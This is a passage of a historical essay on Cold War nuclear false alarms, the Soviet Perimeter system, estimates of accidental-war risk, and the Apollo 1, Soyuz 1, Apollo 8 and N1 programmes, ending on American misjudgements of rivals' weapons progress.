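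Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became the leading critic of launch on warning, argued that the practice was central to Soviet planning by then. The documents that would settle this remain secret. Khromov was well placed to know the official procedure, but frightened leaders might not have followed it. Podvig concedes that launch on warning was technically possible, though extremely risky when the radars gave so little time.

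### Perimeter

Under the Soviet procedure, if the leaders waited for explosions before ordering a launch, the first ones might kill them. To address this, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter in the 1980s, a system that Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". It let a few officers in a deep bunker launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders straight to the missiles in their silos.

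*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes strict conditions for using the Soviet Perimeter system. The leadership had to have issued the preliminary command, and the system's bunker had to have detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff. Soviet planners discussed a fully automatic version, which they would have switched on in a crisis after warning the Americans, but Podvig finds that the system never operated in that mode.

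Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, probably made a launch on a false alarm less likely, because leaders who trusted it did not have to fire within minutes to be sure of retaliating. But a few officers cut off from Moscow might have had to decide alone whether to launch. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, so it did nothing to deter an American attack.

### Could good organisation make the alert safe?

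Sagan used these alerts to test two theories about dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that organisations can run hazardous systems almost without failure if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are both complex, so that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

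Sagan concluded that the details support the second theory more than the first, although the absence of an accidental war seems to favour the first. The backups are the clearest example. At Moorestown the overlapping radars were off. In 1979 the false data entered the computers that combined the sensors' reports, so having two kinds of sensor did not keep the false attack off the screens. In 1980 the false numbers came from a message meant to check the equipment.

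A backup can also create new dangers. In November 1961 SAC lost contact with the Thule radar and with NORAD at the same time and prepared its whole alert force for take-off. A single telephone switch had failed, cutting circuits that the telephone company had promised were separate. The crew of a bomber circling over Thule as a backup contacted the base and cleared up the mistake, but a bomber on one of these flights later crashed there.

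Sagan was also sceptical that organisations learn from false alarms. Test data was mistaken for an attack in 1962 and again in 1979, and Podvig mentions a similar Soviet accident in the 1970s. Officials tended to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician, which let them avoid asking whether the design was sound.

NORAD did apparently learn from the November alarm, as it launched no fighters in June 1980. After the June alarms it changed the message format, gave its officers a display of what they were transmitting, and got its separate test computer, with approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months coming through in under two. People caught every false alarm, but they did so in helpful conditions, such as calm relations in 1979 and an implausibly small apparent attack in 1983. Sagan worried about an alarm that came during a crisis or at the same time as a real Soviet missile test. In March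 1980 a Soviet training launch from a submarine did set off a high-level American conference.

### The yearly odds

Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, reported that one of Carter's advisers suggested in July 1980 that the White House study the chances of accidental nuclear war, partly because it would look good politically. Soviet designers, by contrast, had set a target. Khromov told Podvig that they aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

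Outsiders have since published estimates. Martin Hellman, the Stanford professor who analysed Sandia's rule for accidental explosions, made one in 2008. He took one crisis as serious as Cuba in about 50 years, or 2 per cent a year. He then guessed that such a crisis had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war:

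- lowest: 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent a year
- highest: 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent a year

Hellman's figure covers wars that grow out of a crisis, with or without a false alarm. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled false alarms directly in 2013. They combined the rate of serious alarms with the chance that officers could not resolve one in time and the chance that leaders would then fire. Their central estimates of the risk were around 1 per cent a year, with a range from a small fraction of that to several per cent.

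The last steps in both calculations are guesses, because no leader has ever faced an unresolved warning of a large attack. The absence of a nuclear war so far does not narrow the range much either, because the chance of getting through 60 years without one is about 74 per cent if the annual risk is 0.5 per cent, and still about 55 per cent if it is 1 per cent.

### The alert in 2026

The United States still keeps about 400 Minuteman missiles ready to launch within minutes. George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks, and Barack Obama called for relying less on launch under attack, but neither changed the posture as president. In October 2010 a control centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 of these missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card.

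Russia has moved closer to launch on warning, at least in its public statements. In its 2020 doctrine, it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, since the geography that made launch on warning risky for the Soviet Union hasn't changed. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, saw no reason to believe that Russia or the United States had given up the option (Dvorkin (2015)). By 2025 Russia seemed to have only three working early-warning satellites, which would leave its leaders relying mostly on radars, which give 15 minutes of warning.

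## Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1: two spacecraft lost in 1967

Unlike a false alarm in a missile warning centre, which put whole countries at risk, the race to the Moon mostly endangered the crews and launch workers. On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad. Less than three months later, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of his Soyuz spacecraft failed.

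Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 were each planned as the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft, and both governments had a deadline in mind. Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Soviet leaders cared more about November 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, and hoped to send two men around the Moon by then.

### Fire in a sealed cabin

Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were due to launch on 21 February for a two-week flight. On 27 January they rehearsed the countdown, strapped into the sealed spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket.

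The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the outside air pressure. Sea-level air contains only about 3 pounds per square inch of oxygen, so the cabin had more than five times the usual amount. In orbit the crew would also have breathed pure oxygen, but at about 5 pounds per square inch. With a single gas, the designers did not have to measure and control a mixture.

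At about 6:30 p.m. the electric power dipped briefly, and fire followed. The Apollo 204 Review Board, named after the mission's number, never proved what started it. NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* gives the most probable cause as an electric arc near the floor on the left side, where wiring ran to the equipment that supplied the crew's oxygen. The board found faults in how the contractor had designed, made and repaired the wiring. Flammable coolant had often leaked from soldered joints in the same equipment, and many other flammable materials lay close to places where a spark might start.

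The inner hatch opened inwards. The fire heated the gas and raised the cabin pressure, and every extra pound per square inch added hundreds of pounds of force holding the hatch shut, so the crew could not have opened it. The cabin then burst, and the men soon lost consciousness from the toxic gases.

Workers took about five minutes to open the hatches, using emergency gear not designed for so much smoke. The first firemen arrived eight or nine minutes after the alarm, and the first doctors at least 12 minutes after. No fire, rescue or medical team was standing by, because neither NASA nor the contractor had classed the test as hazardous. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, the safety office there considered this the key finding in the report, since the usual precautions depended on that classification.

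A Senate committee asked why everyone had missed the danger of fire. According to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), an extract from the committee's report, the only explanation it received was that a fire needs fuel, oxygen and an ignition source, and officials believed they had removed every ignition source. They had left the fuel and oxygen in place, so preventing a fire depended entirely on eliminating ignition sources in a cabin full of wiring.

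Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, surveyed the literature on cabin atmospheres for NASA in 1964. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* recounts his warning that most fabrics, and even supposedly flameproof materials, would burn violently in pure oxygen. But NASA had tested spacecraft in pure oxygen for years without a fire, and the senators concluded that this success had led to "overconfidence and complacency".

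### The Phillips review

The best-known earlier warning concerned delays and cost overruns. In late 1965 Major General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, took a team to North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft and the second stage of the Moon rocket. Both were behind schedule and over budget, and the first spacecraft meant for a crew was more than a year late.

NASA's *Phillips Report* (1965) describes poor workmanship at North American Aviation, high rates of rejected parts, and many defects that the company's inspectors had missed and NASA's had caught. Hardware was leaving the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do. George Mueller, Phillips's superior, told the company's president, Lee Atwood, that he had "absolutely no confidence" the company would meet its future commitments.

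The review's main text does not mention cabin fires, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo about the review, judges that it had little direct bearing on the disaster. But the review does describe the kind of factory that would produce faulty wiring. The spacecraft that burned was delivered with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers issued 623 more change orders after that.

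Phillips and Mueller asked for better quality, but also for fewer people and no more delay. Mueller's stated aim was to carry out Apollo "on schedule and within planned costs". Competition with the Soviet Union was only part of his reason. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* describes his argument to Congress that a slower programme would cost more, because NASA would have to pay the same workforce for longer.

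### Twenty months on the ground

NASA set up the Review Board on the night of the fire. At one point 1,500 people were supporting its work, according to Apollo Explorer. Investigators took the spacecraft apart piece by piece and set fire to a full-scale mock-up, which burned much as the real one had. The board delivered its report on 5 April.

The review board asked NASA to restrict flammable materials, give crews a quicker way out, run fire tests on complete mock-ups and stop connecting or disconnecting live wiring in the cabin. It asked only for more study of adding a second gas to the oxygen, because that would bring new problems, such as detecting a bad mixture in flight. NASA eventually filled the cabin with oxygen and nitrogen on the pad and switched to low-pressure pure oxygen in space. It also fitted a hatch that opened outwards within seconds.

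The first crew to fly the redesigned ship, on Apollo 7, took off on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire.

### Three test flights, three failures

The fire gave the Soviet programme a chance to catch up. No cosmonaut had flown since March 1965, and since then the Americans had flown ten two-man Gemini missions and learned to dock spacecraft in orbit. Sergei Korolev had died in January 1966, and his former deputy Vasily Mishin now ran the design bureau.

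Mishin planned an ambitious first crewed flight for Soyuz in response to Gemini. Komarov would go up alone in Soyuz 1, and three men would follow a day later in Soyuz 2. The ships would dock, which no Soviet spacecraft had done before, and two of the three men would spacewalk to Soyuz 1 and return to Earth with Komarov.

Soyuz was not ready for this. The historian Asif Siddiqi, in *Challenge to Apollo*, which NASA published, reports that engineers found 2,123 defects in the first flight model and needed four months to clear them instead of the planned 30 days. Two of seven parachute drops from an aircraft failed. Then came the flights without crews:

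- **28 November 1966.** The ship lost nearly all the propellant for its main steering jets within 15 minutes. Controllers got it out of orbit two days later, but it overshot towards China and its automatic self-destruct charge blew it up.
- **14 December 1966.** The rocket shut down at ignition. About 27 minutes later, when workers had returned to the pad, the escape system fired by itself and set the spacecraft alight. The explosion destroyed the pad and killed an officer. As at the R-16 pad six years earlier, people had gone back to a fuelled rocket with a live system on board.
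- **7 February 1967.** The ship came down on the frozen Aral Sea and sank through the ice, because a badly fitted plug had left a hole in the heat shield. A crew, who would not have been wearing spacesuits, would have died.

Siddiqi thinks an outsider would have expected another flight without a crew. Mishin's deputies asked the designers of each system, and most of them recommended making the next flight a crewed one. Their case had some merit, because many of the steering failures had been in systems that a pilot could have operated by hand, and the engineers had since made the heat shield in one piece. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief, objected that the new shield needed more testing, but the majority overruled him.

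On 25 March the head of the Military-Industrial Commission, which managed the defence industry, asked whether the equipment would work. General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, answered that Mishin had repeatedly promised the shield was sound, and added, "We believe Mishin".

On 14 April, engineers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships, according to *Fifty years later*, Siddiqi's 2017 account of the flight in The Space Review. Anatoly Kirillov, a deputy chief of the launch site, called the ships "undercooked", and Mishin angrily told Kirillov that he would teach him how to work, according to RussianSpaceWeb. On 15 April, Kamanin wrote in his diary that he was less confident than he had been before earlier flights, but lacked strong enough grounds to object.

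### Komarov's flight

Soyuz 1 took off before dawn on 23 April. Komarov soon reported that he could see only one of the two solar panels. The other had snagged on the ship's outer cover, leaving him with about half the electric current he needed and the ship off balance. A sensor that used the Sun and stars to point the ship had fogged over. A second system, which sensed charged particles around the ship, was unreliable because exhaust from the steering jets interfered with it.

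Planners had agreed before the launch to cancel Soyuz 2 if there was a power shortage, and they did cancel it, although Mishin resisted for a while. One idea had been to send the second crew up to free the panel by hand. By one account, two of the men left on the ground complained of "excessive caution and indecisiveness".

To return to Earth, Komarov had to point the engine the right way and fire it before his batteries ran out. The first attempt failed because the ship flew through a region with too few charged particles for its orientation sensor to work, and the computer correctly blocked the engine from firing. The second also failed. On the third, he used a procedure no cosmonaut had trained for. He lined the ship up by eye against the Earth's horizon and used gyroscopes to hold it steady through the night side. Back in daylight, he corrected it by hand again, fired the engine for 146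 seconds and reported, "All is normal."

At about 9.5 km the lid of Soyuz 1's parachute container came off, and a small parachute pulled on the large one packed inside, but the large one stayed stuck. Instruments detected that the capsule was falling too fast and released the reserve, which tangled with the small parachute still attached above it and never filled. The capsule hit the ground at about 144 km/h, killing Komarov. The rockets meant to soften the landing went off after impact and started a fire.

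### Why the second crew would probably have died

The official inquiry blamed a difference in air pressure. When the lid came off the parachute container, the pressure inside fell to that of the outside air at high altitude, while the cabin around it was still at sea-level pressure. The cabin air pushed the container's walls inwards and clamped the parachute.

None of the three earlier test flights could have revealed the parachute fault that destroyed Soyuz 1. One ship blew up before landing and another never left the pad. The third came down with a hole in its underside, which let the cabin pressure even out and so removed the pressure difference that jammed the parachute on Soyuz 1. The fault did not appear in four drop tests either, and investigators attributed that to chance.

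In the 1990s, Boris Chertok, one of Mishin's deputies, published a different explanation, which The Space Review quotes. Workers baked each capsule in a large oven to harden its heat protection. By Chertok's account, they baked the capsules for Soyuz 1 and 2 without the covers for the parachute containers, apparently because the covers weren't ready, and the containers' inside walls came out rough and sticky. Some factory workers angrily denied this, and Mishin believed for years that somebody had packed the parachute badly.

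Soyuz 2 had the same parachute container and, if Chertok is right, had been heated in the same oven. Siddiqi concludes that if the mission had gone to plan, all four cosmonauts would almost certainly have died, three in Soyuz 1 and one in Soyuz 2. "Probably" seems safer than "almost certainly", since the design had survived some drop tests and a packing error might have affected only one ship. Still, the jammed solar panel on Soyuz 1 very likely saved the three cosmonauts who were due to launch on Soyuz 2.

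### The 203 faults and the sacrifice for Gagarin

A more dramatic version is far better known. According to Vice, engineers and cosmonauts listed 203 faults in a ten-page report, and a KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev, passed it to a superior, who took no action on it and banned him from talking to anyone in the space programme again. Komarov supposedly knew he would die. In the version that Wee (2012) reposted, he refuses to step down because his backup, Yuri Gagarin, would then have to fly, "and he'll die instead of me".

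Part of this fits the record. Gagarin was the backup, and the engineers knew of a great many faults. But the counts that Siddiqi found, 2,123 in 1966 and 101 in April 1967, come from ordinary engineering reviews. He describes people who objected openly in meetings and lost the vote, and no suppressed report of 203 faults appears in his two accounts. Even the objectors did not think the parachutes would fail, according to The Space Review, so Komarov could hardly have known what would kill him. (Kamanin had written in 1966 that the parachutes were worse than those of the first Soviet spacecraft, but he did not raise this when the commission met.)

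The timeline also doesn't fit the story that Komarov sacrificed himself for Gagarin. Officials had replaced Gagarin with Komarov as the leading candidate in April 1966, a year before the flight and months before any Soyuz had flown. Gagarin, who became the backup, had pushed hard for a second flight, and RussianSpaceWeb reports that Chertok heard him express impatience.

The story also has Gagarin turning up on launch day and demanding a spacesuit. Komarov flew in a woollen suit and a jacket.

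Komarov is said to have died screaming at the engineers, but he sounds calm in the recordings until the capsule entered the atmosphere. After that nobody could have heard him, because the main radio aerials were in the parachute lines. Nobody can disprove that Komarov and Russayev talked privately, and Russayev may well have heard him voice some fear, but this is weak evidence that the flight was a suicide mission.

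### How much was the race?

Apollo 1's preparations show plenty of evidence of hurry. Engineers issued 209 pages of changes to the test procedure the evening before the fire and four more the next morning. The list of problems to settle before the test was unsigned, and the agreement to proceed was only verbal. The board judged that the late pages left people too little time to learn the procedure but did not contribute to the accident.

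More time might have produced better wiring, but NASA would probably still have filled the cabin with pure oxygen, because it had done so before Apollo and saw no reason to stop. Grissom had expected serious accidents in testing new spacecraft, and *American Spacecraft* notes that most people who shared this expectation thought the accidents would happen in space. Habit seems to have contributed more to the fire than competition with the Soviet Union did, with schedule pressure making a spark more likely.

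Soyuz 1 was nearly the reverse. The race is much easier to connect with the decision to put a man on board than with the jammed parachute, which was an ordinary engineering mistake that careful people had missed. If Chertok is right about the missing covers, haste at the factory may have caused the jam. But when the decision to fly a crew was made, the Soviets had not flown one for two years, May Day was a week away, and a deputy minister was visiting the assembly shop every morning and signing bonuses for faster work. One more uncrewed flight with a sound heat shield would probably have crashed with nobody on board.

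Mishin denied the connection. In 1990 he complained of officials who shouted "Let's go, let's go!" at exhausted engineers, but insisted that no designer would have approved a system he doubted. He had reason to say so, having approved the flight himself. Most designers did vote for it, though, and nobody has found an order from Brezhnev to launch. Siddiqi thinks the pressure was mostly implicit, and that the leading designers may have feared for their jobs.

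Six weeks before Komarov's flight, Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that haste had killed the Apollo astronauts and that the Soviet programme was in no such hurry.

### An open inquiry and a closed one

Neither inquiry was fully independent. NASA's board was investigating its own agency and was chaired by the director of a NASA laboratory. The Soviet commission was even less independent, because its chairman, Dmitry Ustinov, was the Party official who oversaw the space programme, and Mishin was also on the commission.

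In the United States, Congress provided an outside check on NASA. Senators questioned the board, then NASA head James Webb, and then Atwood. During the hearings they learned of the Phillips review, which Webb apparently hadn't known existed. NASA had not volunteered it, so openness depended on Congress's power to question officials.

The Soviet public heard nothing for twelve hours, and was then told that Komarov had completed his programme and died when the parachute cords twisted. The statement did not mention the solar panel or the second ship. The Space Review reports that his family guessed something was wrong when their telephone went dead.

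The Soviet engineers did good work in secret. The group studying the landing finished by 20 June 1967, though the full report took until autumn 1968. The engineers made the parachute container conical and larger, polished its inside walls, added a separate way to release the small parachute and began photographing the packing. The polishing would also have fixed rough walls, whether or not anyone on the commission knew about the oven. Soyuz carried a crew again on 26 October 1968, 18 months after the crash and 15 days after Apollo 7, so secrecy did not make the repair slower.

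The commission was limited in what it could find out about people's actions. Fedor Tkachev, the chief parachute designer, lost his job in 1968 after two more test failures, although Chertok's account would have cleared his institute of blame. Any factory workers who knew about the missing covers had good reason to keep quiet. When Chertok investigated in the early 1990s, he could not find anyone still alive who remembered why the covers had been missing.

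## Apollo 8 and the N1: two ways of hurrying a Moon rocket

The deaths of 1967 delayed both Moon programmes, but their deadlines stayed the same. Each programme also needed a rocket far bigger than any its engineers had flown. The Americans had the Saturn V, and the Soviets had the N1, which stood 105 metres tall with its spacecraft on top. Both rockets were late, and the two programmes' managers saved time by skipping different tests.

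### All-up testing

Rocket engineers usually tested a new rocket in steps, flying the first stage with dead weight above it and adding a working second stage only after the first had flown successfully. In October 1963 George Mueller, who had just taken over NASA's human spaceflight office, told the agency's centres to stop testing this way. Mueller (1963), in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, asked for "all-up" flights, with every stage live and a complete spacecraft on top from the first launch. He wanted two successful flights before anyone rode the rocket. The official schedule was more cautious and put the first crew on the seventh Saturn V.

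Apollo was behind schedule and over budget, and the Air Force had already developed the Minuteman missile using all-up testing. Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Alabama had learned from hard experience not to make more than one major change between flights. To them the idea had "an unrealistic ring", according to *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. If all-up testing had failed, Mueller said later, "The whole Apollo program and my reputation would have gone down the drain" (Missouri S&T's *George Mueller*).

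All-up testing reduced the number of test flights but kept the ground tests. NASA fired each Saturn V engine on a test stand, then fired each finished first stage with all five engines running, and flew the same engines afterwards. Engineers therefore had several chances to find a bad engine before it could hurt anyone.

The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967 and worked very well. The second, Apollo 6, flew without a crew in April 1968 and had three faults. The first stage shook lengthwise, an effect engineers call pogo, because the thrust was pulsing in time with the rocket's natural vibration. Two of the second stage's five engines shut down early. In orbit, the third stage's engine failed to restart, which it would have to do to send a crew to the Moon.

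Engineers traced the engine trouble to a thin fuel line that had broken from vibration. Long ground testing had missed the fault because frost formed on the line and damped the vibration. No frost formed in the near-vacuum where the upper stages fly. Mueller had asked for two successful flights before a crew flew, and he had one success and perhaps a partial one.

### August 1968

The next mission was meant to test the lunar lander with a crew in Earth orbit. The lander reached Florida in June with many defects, and electromagnetic interference kept spoiling its checkout tests. By early August it was not expected to be ready until March 1969, according to *The Shakedown Cruises*, a NASA manager's first-hand account.

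George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, had expected this. He had a good command ship, a Saturn V and no lander, and he thought NASA would miss Kennedy's deadline unless the Saturn V flew in 1968. So he proposed sending the crew to the Moon without a lander. Apollo Explorer reports that he kept the idea to himself until engineers had dealt with the pogo problem. On 9 August he presented it to officials from the three spaceflight centres, and none could name a technical obstacle that would rule it out (NASA's *50 Years Ago* (2018)).

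The danger was that Apollo 8 had only one main engine, which had to fire behind the Moon to put the crew into orbit and again to bring them home. Later flights also carried a lander, with a second engine and its own oxygen and batteries.

NASA made the commitment in stages. James Webb, its head, agreed provisionally in August but held back final approval until Apollo 7 had tested the command ship in Earth orbit in October. A NASA memorandum on American Spacecraft lists the points at which the flight could still be changed to a safer one. The crew would stay in Earth orbit if something looked wrong there, and if it looked wrong near the Moon, they would skip the engine firing that would put them into lunar orbit and loop round the far side towards home.

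### What NASA knew about the Russians

Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, wrote in 1988 that his boss, Deke Slayton, had told him the CIA expected the Russians to send men around the Moon by the end of 1968. A CIA memorandum from October 1968 called the likely Apollo 8 flight "a result of the direct intelligence support" that one of the agency's offices had given NASA.

The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* is sceptical of both. In his memoir, Slayton attributes the change entirely to the schedule, and neither NASA's records of the decision nor Low's diary mentions Soviet plans. In April the CIA had judged a crewed Soviet flight around the Moon possible in late 1968 but more likely in 1969. Secrecy might explain some of the omissions from NASA's files, but newspapers had reported the Soviet test flights, so Low could have mentioned those.

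The lander's delay explains Low's proposal better than Soviet competition does, but that competition may have mattered more to the people who had to approve it. The CIA was briefing Webb regularly on Soviet plans, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *To Boldly Go*. In September, after the provisional approval, the uncrewed Soviet ship Zond 5 flew round the Moon and came back. Thomas Paine, who had succeeded Webb as acting head, gave the final approval in November.

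William Anders, one of the crew, later said he had given the flight about one chance in three of full success, one in three of coming home without reaching its goal, and one in three of not coming home. Borman's wife Susan recalled asking Christopher Kraft, who ran flight operations, for an honest figure and hearing "fifty-fifty". Nobody calculated these numbers, and the stories date from after the flight had become famous, but they show that some of those closest to the decision did not think the flight was safe. The Space Review's *Spooky Apollo* (2018) reports that Newsweek had an alternative cover ready with the words "Apollo Tragedy".

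Apollo 8 left on 21 December 1968, orbited the Moon ten times and came home safely.

### Thirty engines that nobody could try first

The N1's first stage had 30 engines, partly because of a quarrel between Korolev, who began the N1, and Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet engine designer. Glushko wanted to burn storable, poisonous propellants like those of the R-16, while Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen. Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets.

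Kuznetsov's engines were highly efficient, running at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, compared with 70 for the Saturn V's first-stage engines. But each could fire only once. According to Chertok's *Rockets and People* (2011), the factory delivered them in batches of six, and a military inspector chose two to test-fire. If both passed, the other four went onto a rocket without ever having run.

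Sampling like this can catch a bad batch but is likely to miss a rare flaw. Suppose one engine in 20 had a hidden defect. Both test firings would succeed about nine times in ten, yet a stage with 30 engines would have at least one defective engine nearly four times in five.

Engineers had fired the N1's complete second and third stages on a test stand, but not the first. A stand for all 30 first-stage engines would have been expensive and slow to build, and Korolev went without one over the protests of his deputy Leonid Voskresensky. As a result, the 30 engines first ran together on the rocket's first flight. Like the Saturn V, the N1 flew all-up, with three live stages from its first launch.

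To compensate for engines of doubtful reliability, the designers relied on an automatic monitor called KORD. For each engine, it measured the speed of the turbopump (which forces in propellant), the pressure in the combustion chamber, and the temperature and pressure pulses of the gas driving the turbine. When a reading went out of limits, KORD shut the engine down. On the first stage, it also shut down the engine directly opposite to keep the thrust even. The rocket could lose two such pairs at lift-off and still fly.

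KORD could not shut down an engine fast enough to prevent an explosion, because an oxygen pump could destroy itself in less than a hundredth of a second. It could also shut down a healthy engine if electrical noise reached its sensors. Testers in the assembly building had found such noise coming from the rocket's own power supply, fitted a filter, and thought they had solved the problem.

### Four launches

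On 21 February 1969, explosive charges opened the engine valves at ignition and sent a jolt through the wiring. KORD registered the jolt as a runaway pump and shut down a healthy engine and the one opposite it as the rocket rose. Vibration then broke two thin sensor pipes. Hot gas and kerosene leaked and caught fire, and the flames burned through the cable insulation. Current from the power supply got into KORD's sensor wires, and KORD shut down the other 28 engines at once, 69 seconds into the flight. The rocket fell 52 km away and did no damage to the launch site.

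On 3 July 1969, an oxygen pump in the N1 exploded a quarter of a second before the rocket left the ground. The rocket climbed about 200 metres while its engines shut down, until only one was running and tipped it over. It fell back onto the launch pad, and the explosion broke windows six kilometres away. Nobody was hurt, because the range had taken precautions, which had not happened at the R-16 pad in 1960. A second pad three kilometres away survived, but the builders expected repairs to the first to take at least a year, and Apollo 11 left for the Moon thirteen days after the explosion.

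Kuznetsov's team insisted that a loose piece of metal had got into the pump. Raikov, an engine specialist in Mishin's bureau, suspected that the spinning part of the pump had shifted and rubbed against its housing, which can cause an explosion in pure oxygen. Testers had earlier thrown metal shavings and even nuts into such a pump without harming it, so Raikov's theory looks stronger. If he was right, the engine itself was unsafe and flights should stop. Chertok says Raikov dared to tell only Mishin.

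The engineers added filters and a fire-extinguishing system, widened the clearances in the pumps, and prevented KORD from shutting down any engine in the first 50 seconds, so that a failing rocket would at least clear the pad.

When the N1 flew in June 1971, all 30 engines worked, but their exhausts merged into one plume that twisted the rocket about its long axis several times harder than its steering nozzles could resist. The rocket began to spin after 14 seconds and was lost at about 50 seconds, clear of the pads. A test stand might not have revealed the problem, since the calculations had missed it completely.

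The N1 launched on 23 November 1972 had extra steering engines to keep it from spinning, and a digital computer. It flew for 107 seconds, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Failed swan song of the Soviet Moon rocket*, and the first stage had only about five seconds left to burn. Some accounts blame the failure on another exploding oxygen pump, while others blame the planned shutdown of the six central engines, which sent a surge of pressure back through the pipes and burst them. Kuznetsov's side preferred the second explanation, which would clear his engines.

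By then Kuznetsov had developed an engine that could be test-fired before flight, but none of the rockets being built to use it flew. In May 1974 the government replaced Mishin with Glushko, who stopped work on the N1, and the cancellation became official in 1976.

### Bad news in Moscow

Money was a large part of the difference. In December 1966 Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the Soviet space industry's main research institute, told Dmitry Ustinov and other senior officials that the landing planned for 1968 was impossible and that test flights could hardly begin before the end of 1969. By his figures, cancelling every other Soviet space project would have covered only a fifth of the extra money needed. He also wanted much more ground testing.

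By Chertok's account, the officials were furious. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, sided with Ustinov. Vladimir Barmin, who was building the launch pads, agreed with Mozzhorin but decided to keep quiet unless asked. Sergei Okhapkin, speaking for the rocket's designers, said they would meet the deadline "if they help us". The designers had helped cause the problem by routinely understating costs so as not to frighten the finance minister.

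The N1 in fact flew ten months earlier than Mozzhorin thought likely, but not because anyone had found the money for his ground tests.

Before the fourth launch, the minister in charge, Sergei Afanasyev, asked Chertok whether they should postpone it. Chertok replied that he feared only the engines. But Kuznetsov would not withdraw his guarantee for the old engines, so there were no official grounds for waiting, and the better ones were at least a year and a half from flying. In the end, Chertok argued for the launch. His account calls for some caution, since he was responsible for KORD and had reason to emphasize the engines, but he is frank about KORD's part in the first failure and about his own silence at other times.

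Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, also lists economic shortages and gridlock among the managers as problems that affected the N1 from the beginning. Even if engineers had honestly reported every fault, they could still have lacked a test stand.

NASA could be secretive too, as its handling of the Phillips review had shown. Low told his assistant to destroy his first memo on the lunar flight. But when inspectors in Florida reported that the lander was not fit to fly, their managers believed them and changed the mission.

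### Judgement and luck

All four N1 launches failed in the only stage that had never been fired whole on a test stand, so bad luck explains little. Such a firing would very probably have revealed the fire and the electrical fault of the first flight. The Soviet method of finding faults through test flights was reasonable for smaller missiles. Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the missile forces, wrote after the second failure that new missiles normally needed 20 to 60 test flights to become reliable, but that nobody could fly a rocket as large as the N1 that many times. The N1 plan allowed for 12 test flights.

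All-up testing was good judgement, because Mueller had a strong reason to expect the stages to work. Apollo 8 is harder to defend as good judgement. The engineers had understood and fixed the faults of Apollo 6, and the crew could turn back at several points. But the Saturn V had flown only twice, never with those fixes, and the command module had carried a crew only once.

NASA went on to send eight more crews to the Moon. On the way there in April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 and crippled the command ship, and the crew survived by using the lander's engine, oxygen and batteries. Apollo 8 carried no lander, so the same explosion would have killed Borman and his crew.

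## What leaders believed about their rivals, and what was true

George Low could have justified sending Apollo 8 to the Moon without any Soviet rival, because his lander was late. Most of the other gambles depended on what leaders believed about the other side, and historians can now compare those beliefs with what the other side was really doing. American forecasts were often badly wrong, in both directions:

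| What Americans expected | Date of forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany might be two years ahead in building an atomic bomb | Early 1940s | Germany never tried to build one on an industrial scale |
| No Soviet atomic bomb before about 1953 | Late 1940s | First test in August 1949 |
| Perhaps no Soviet hydrogen bomb within ten years | October 1949 | First two-stage test in November 1955 |
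| As many as 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1961 or 1962 | 1958 | At most 25 launchers in September 1961 |

### Germany

Szilard and the other refugees had good reasons for their warning in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best theorists alive, had stayed in Germany. Many scientists thought the Germans might have a two-year lead, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Germans did organise sooner. Their army had a uranium project by September 1939, while the American effort, by Ord's account, spent about three years under a badly run committee with little money. Mark Walker, a leading historian of the German project, judges that the two countries had similar results until the summer of 1942.

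In late 1941 the German army's ordnance office decided that nuclear research could not affect the outcome of the war, and it handed the project to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Speer, the armaments minister, that he was sceptical about a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Speer concluded that a bomb would take three or four years, which was too long to help. Two months later the US Army, unaware of this, formally set up the Manhattan Project.

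The German project continued on a small scale, with a wartime budget of about 10 million marks. Germany spent some two billion on the V-2 rocket, which Speer backed once he had given up on the bomb, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*

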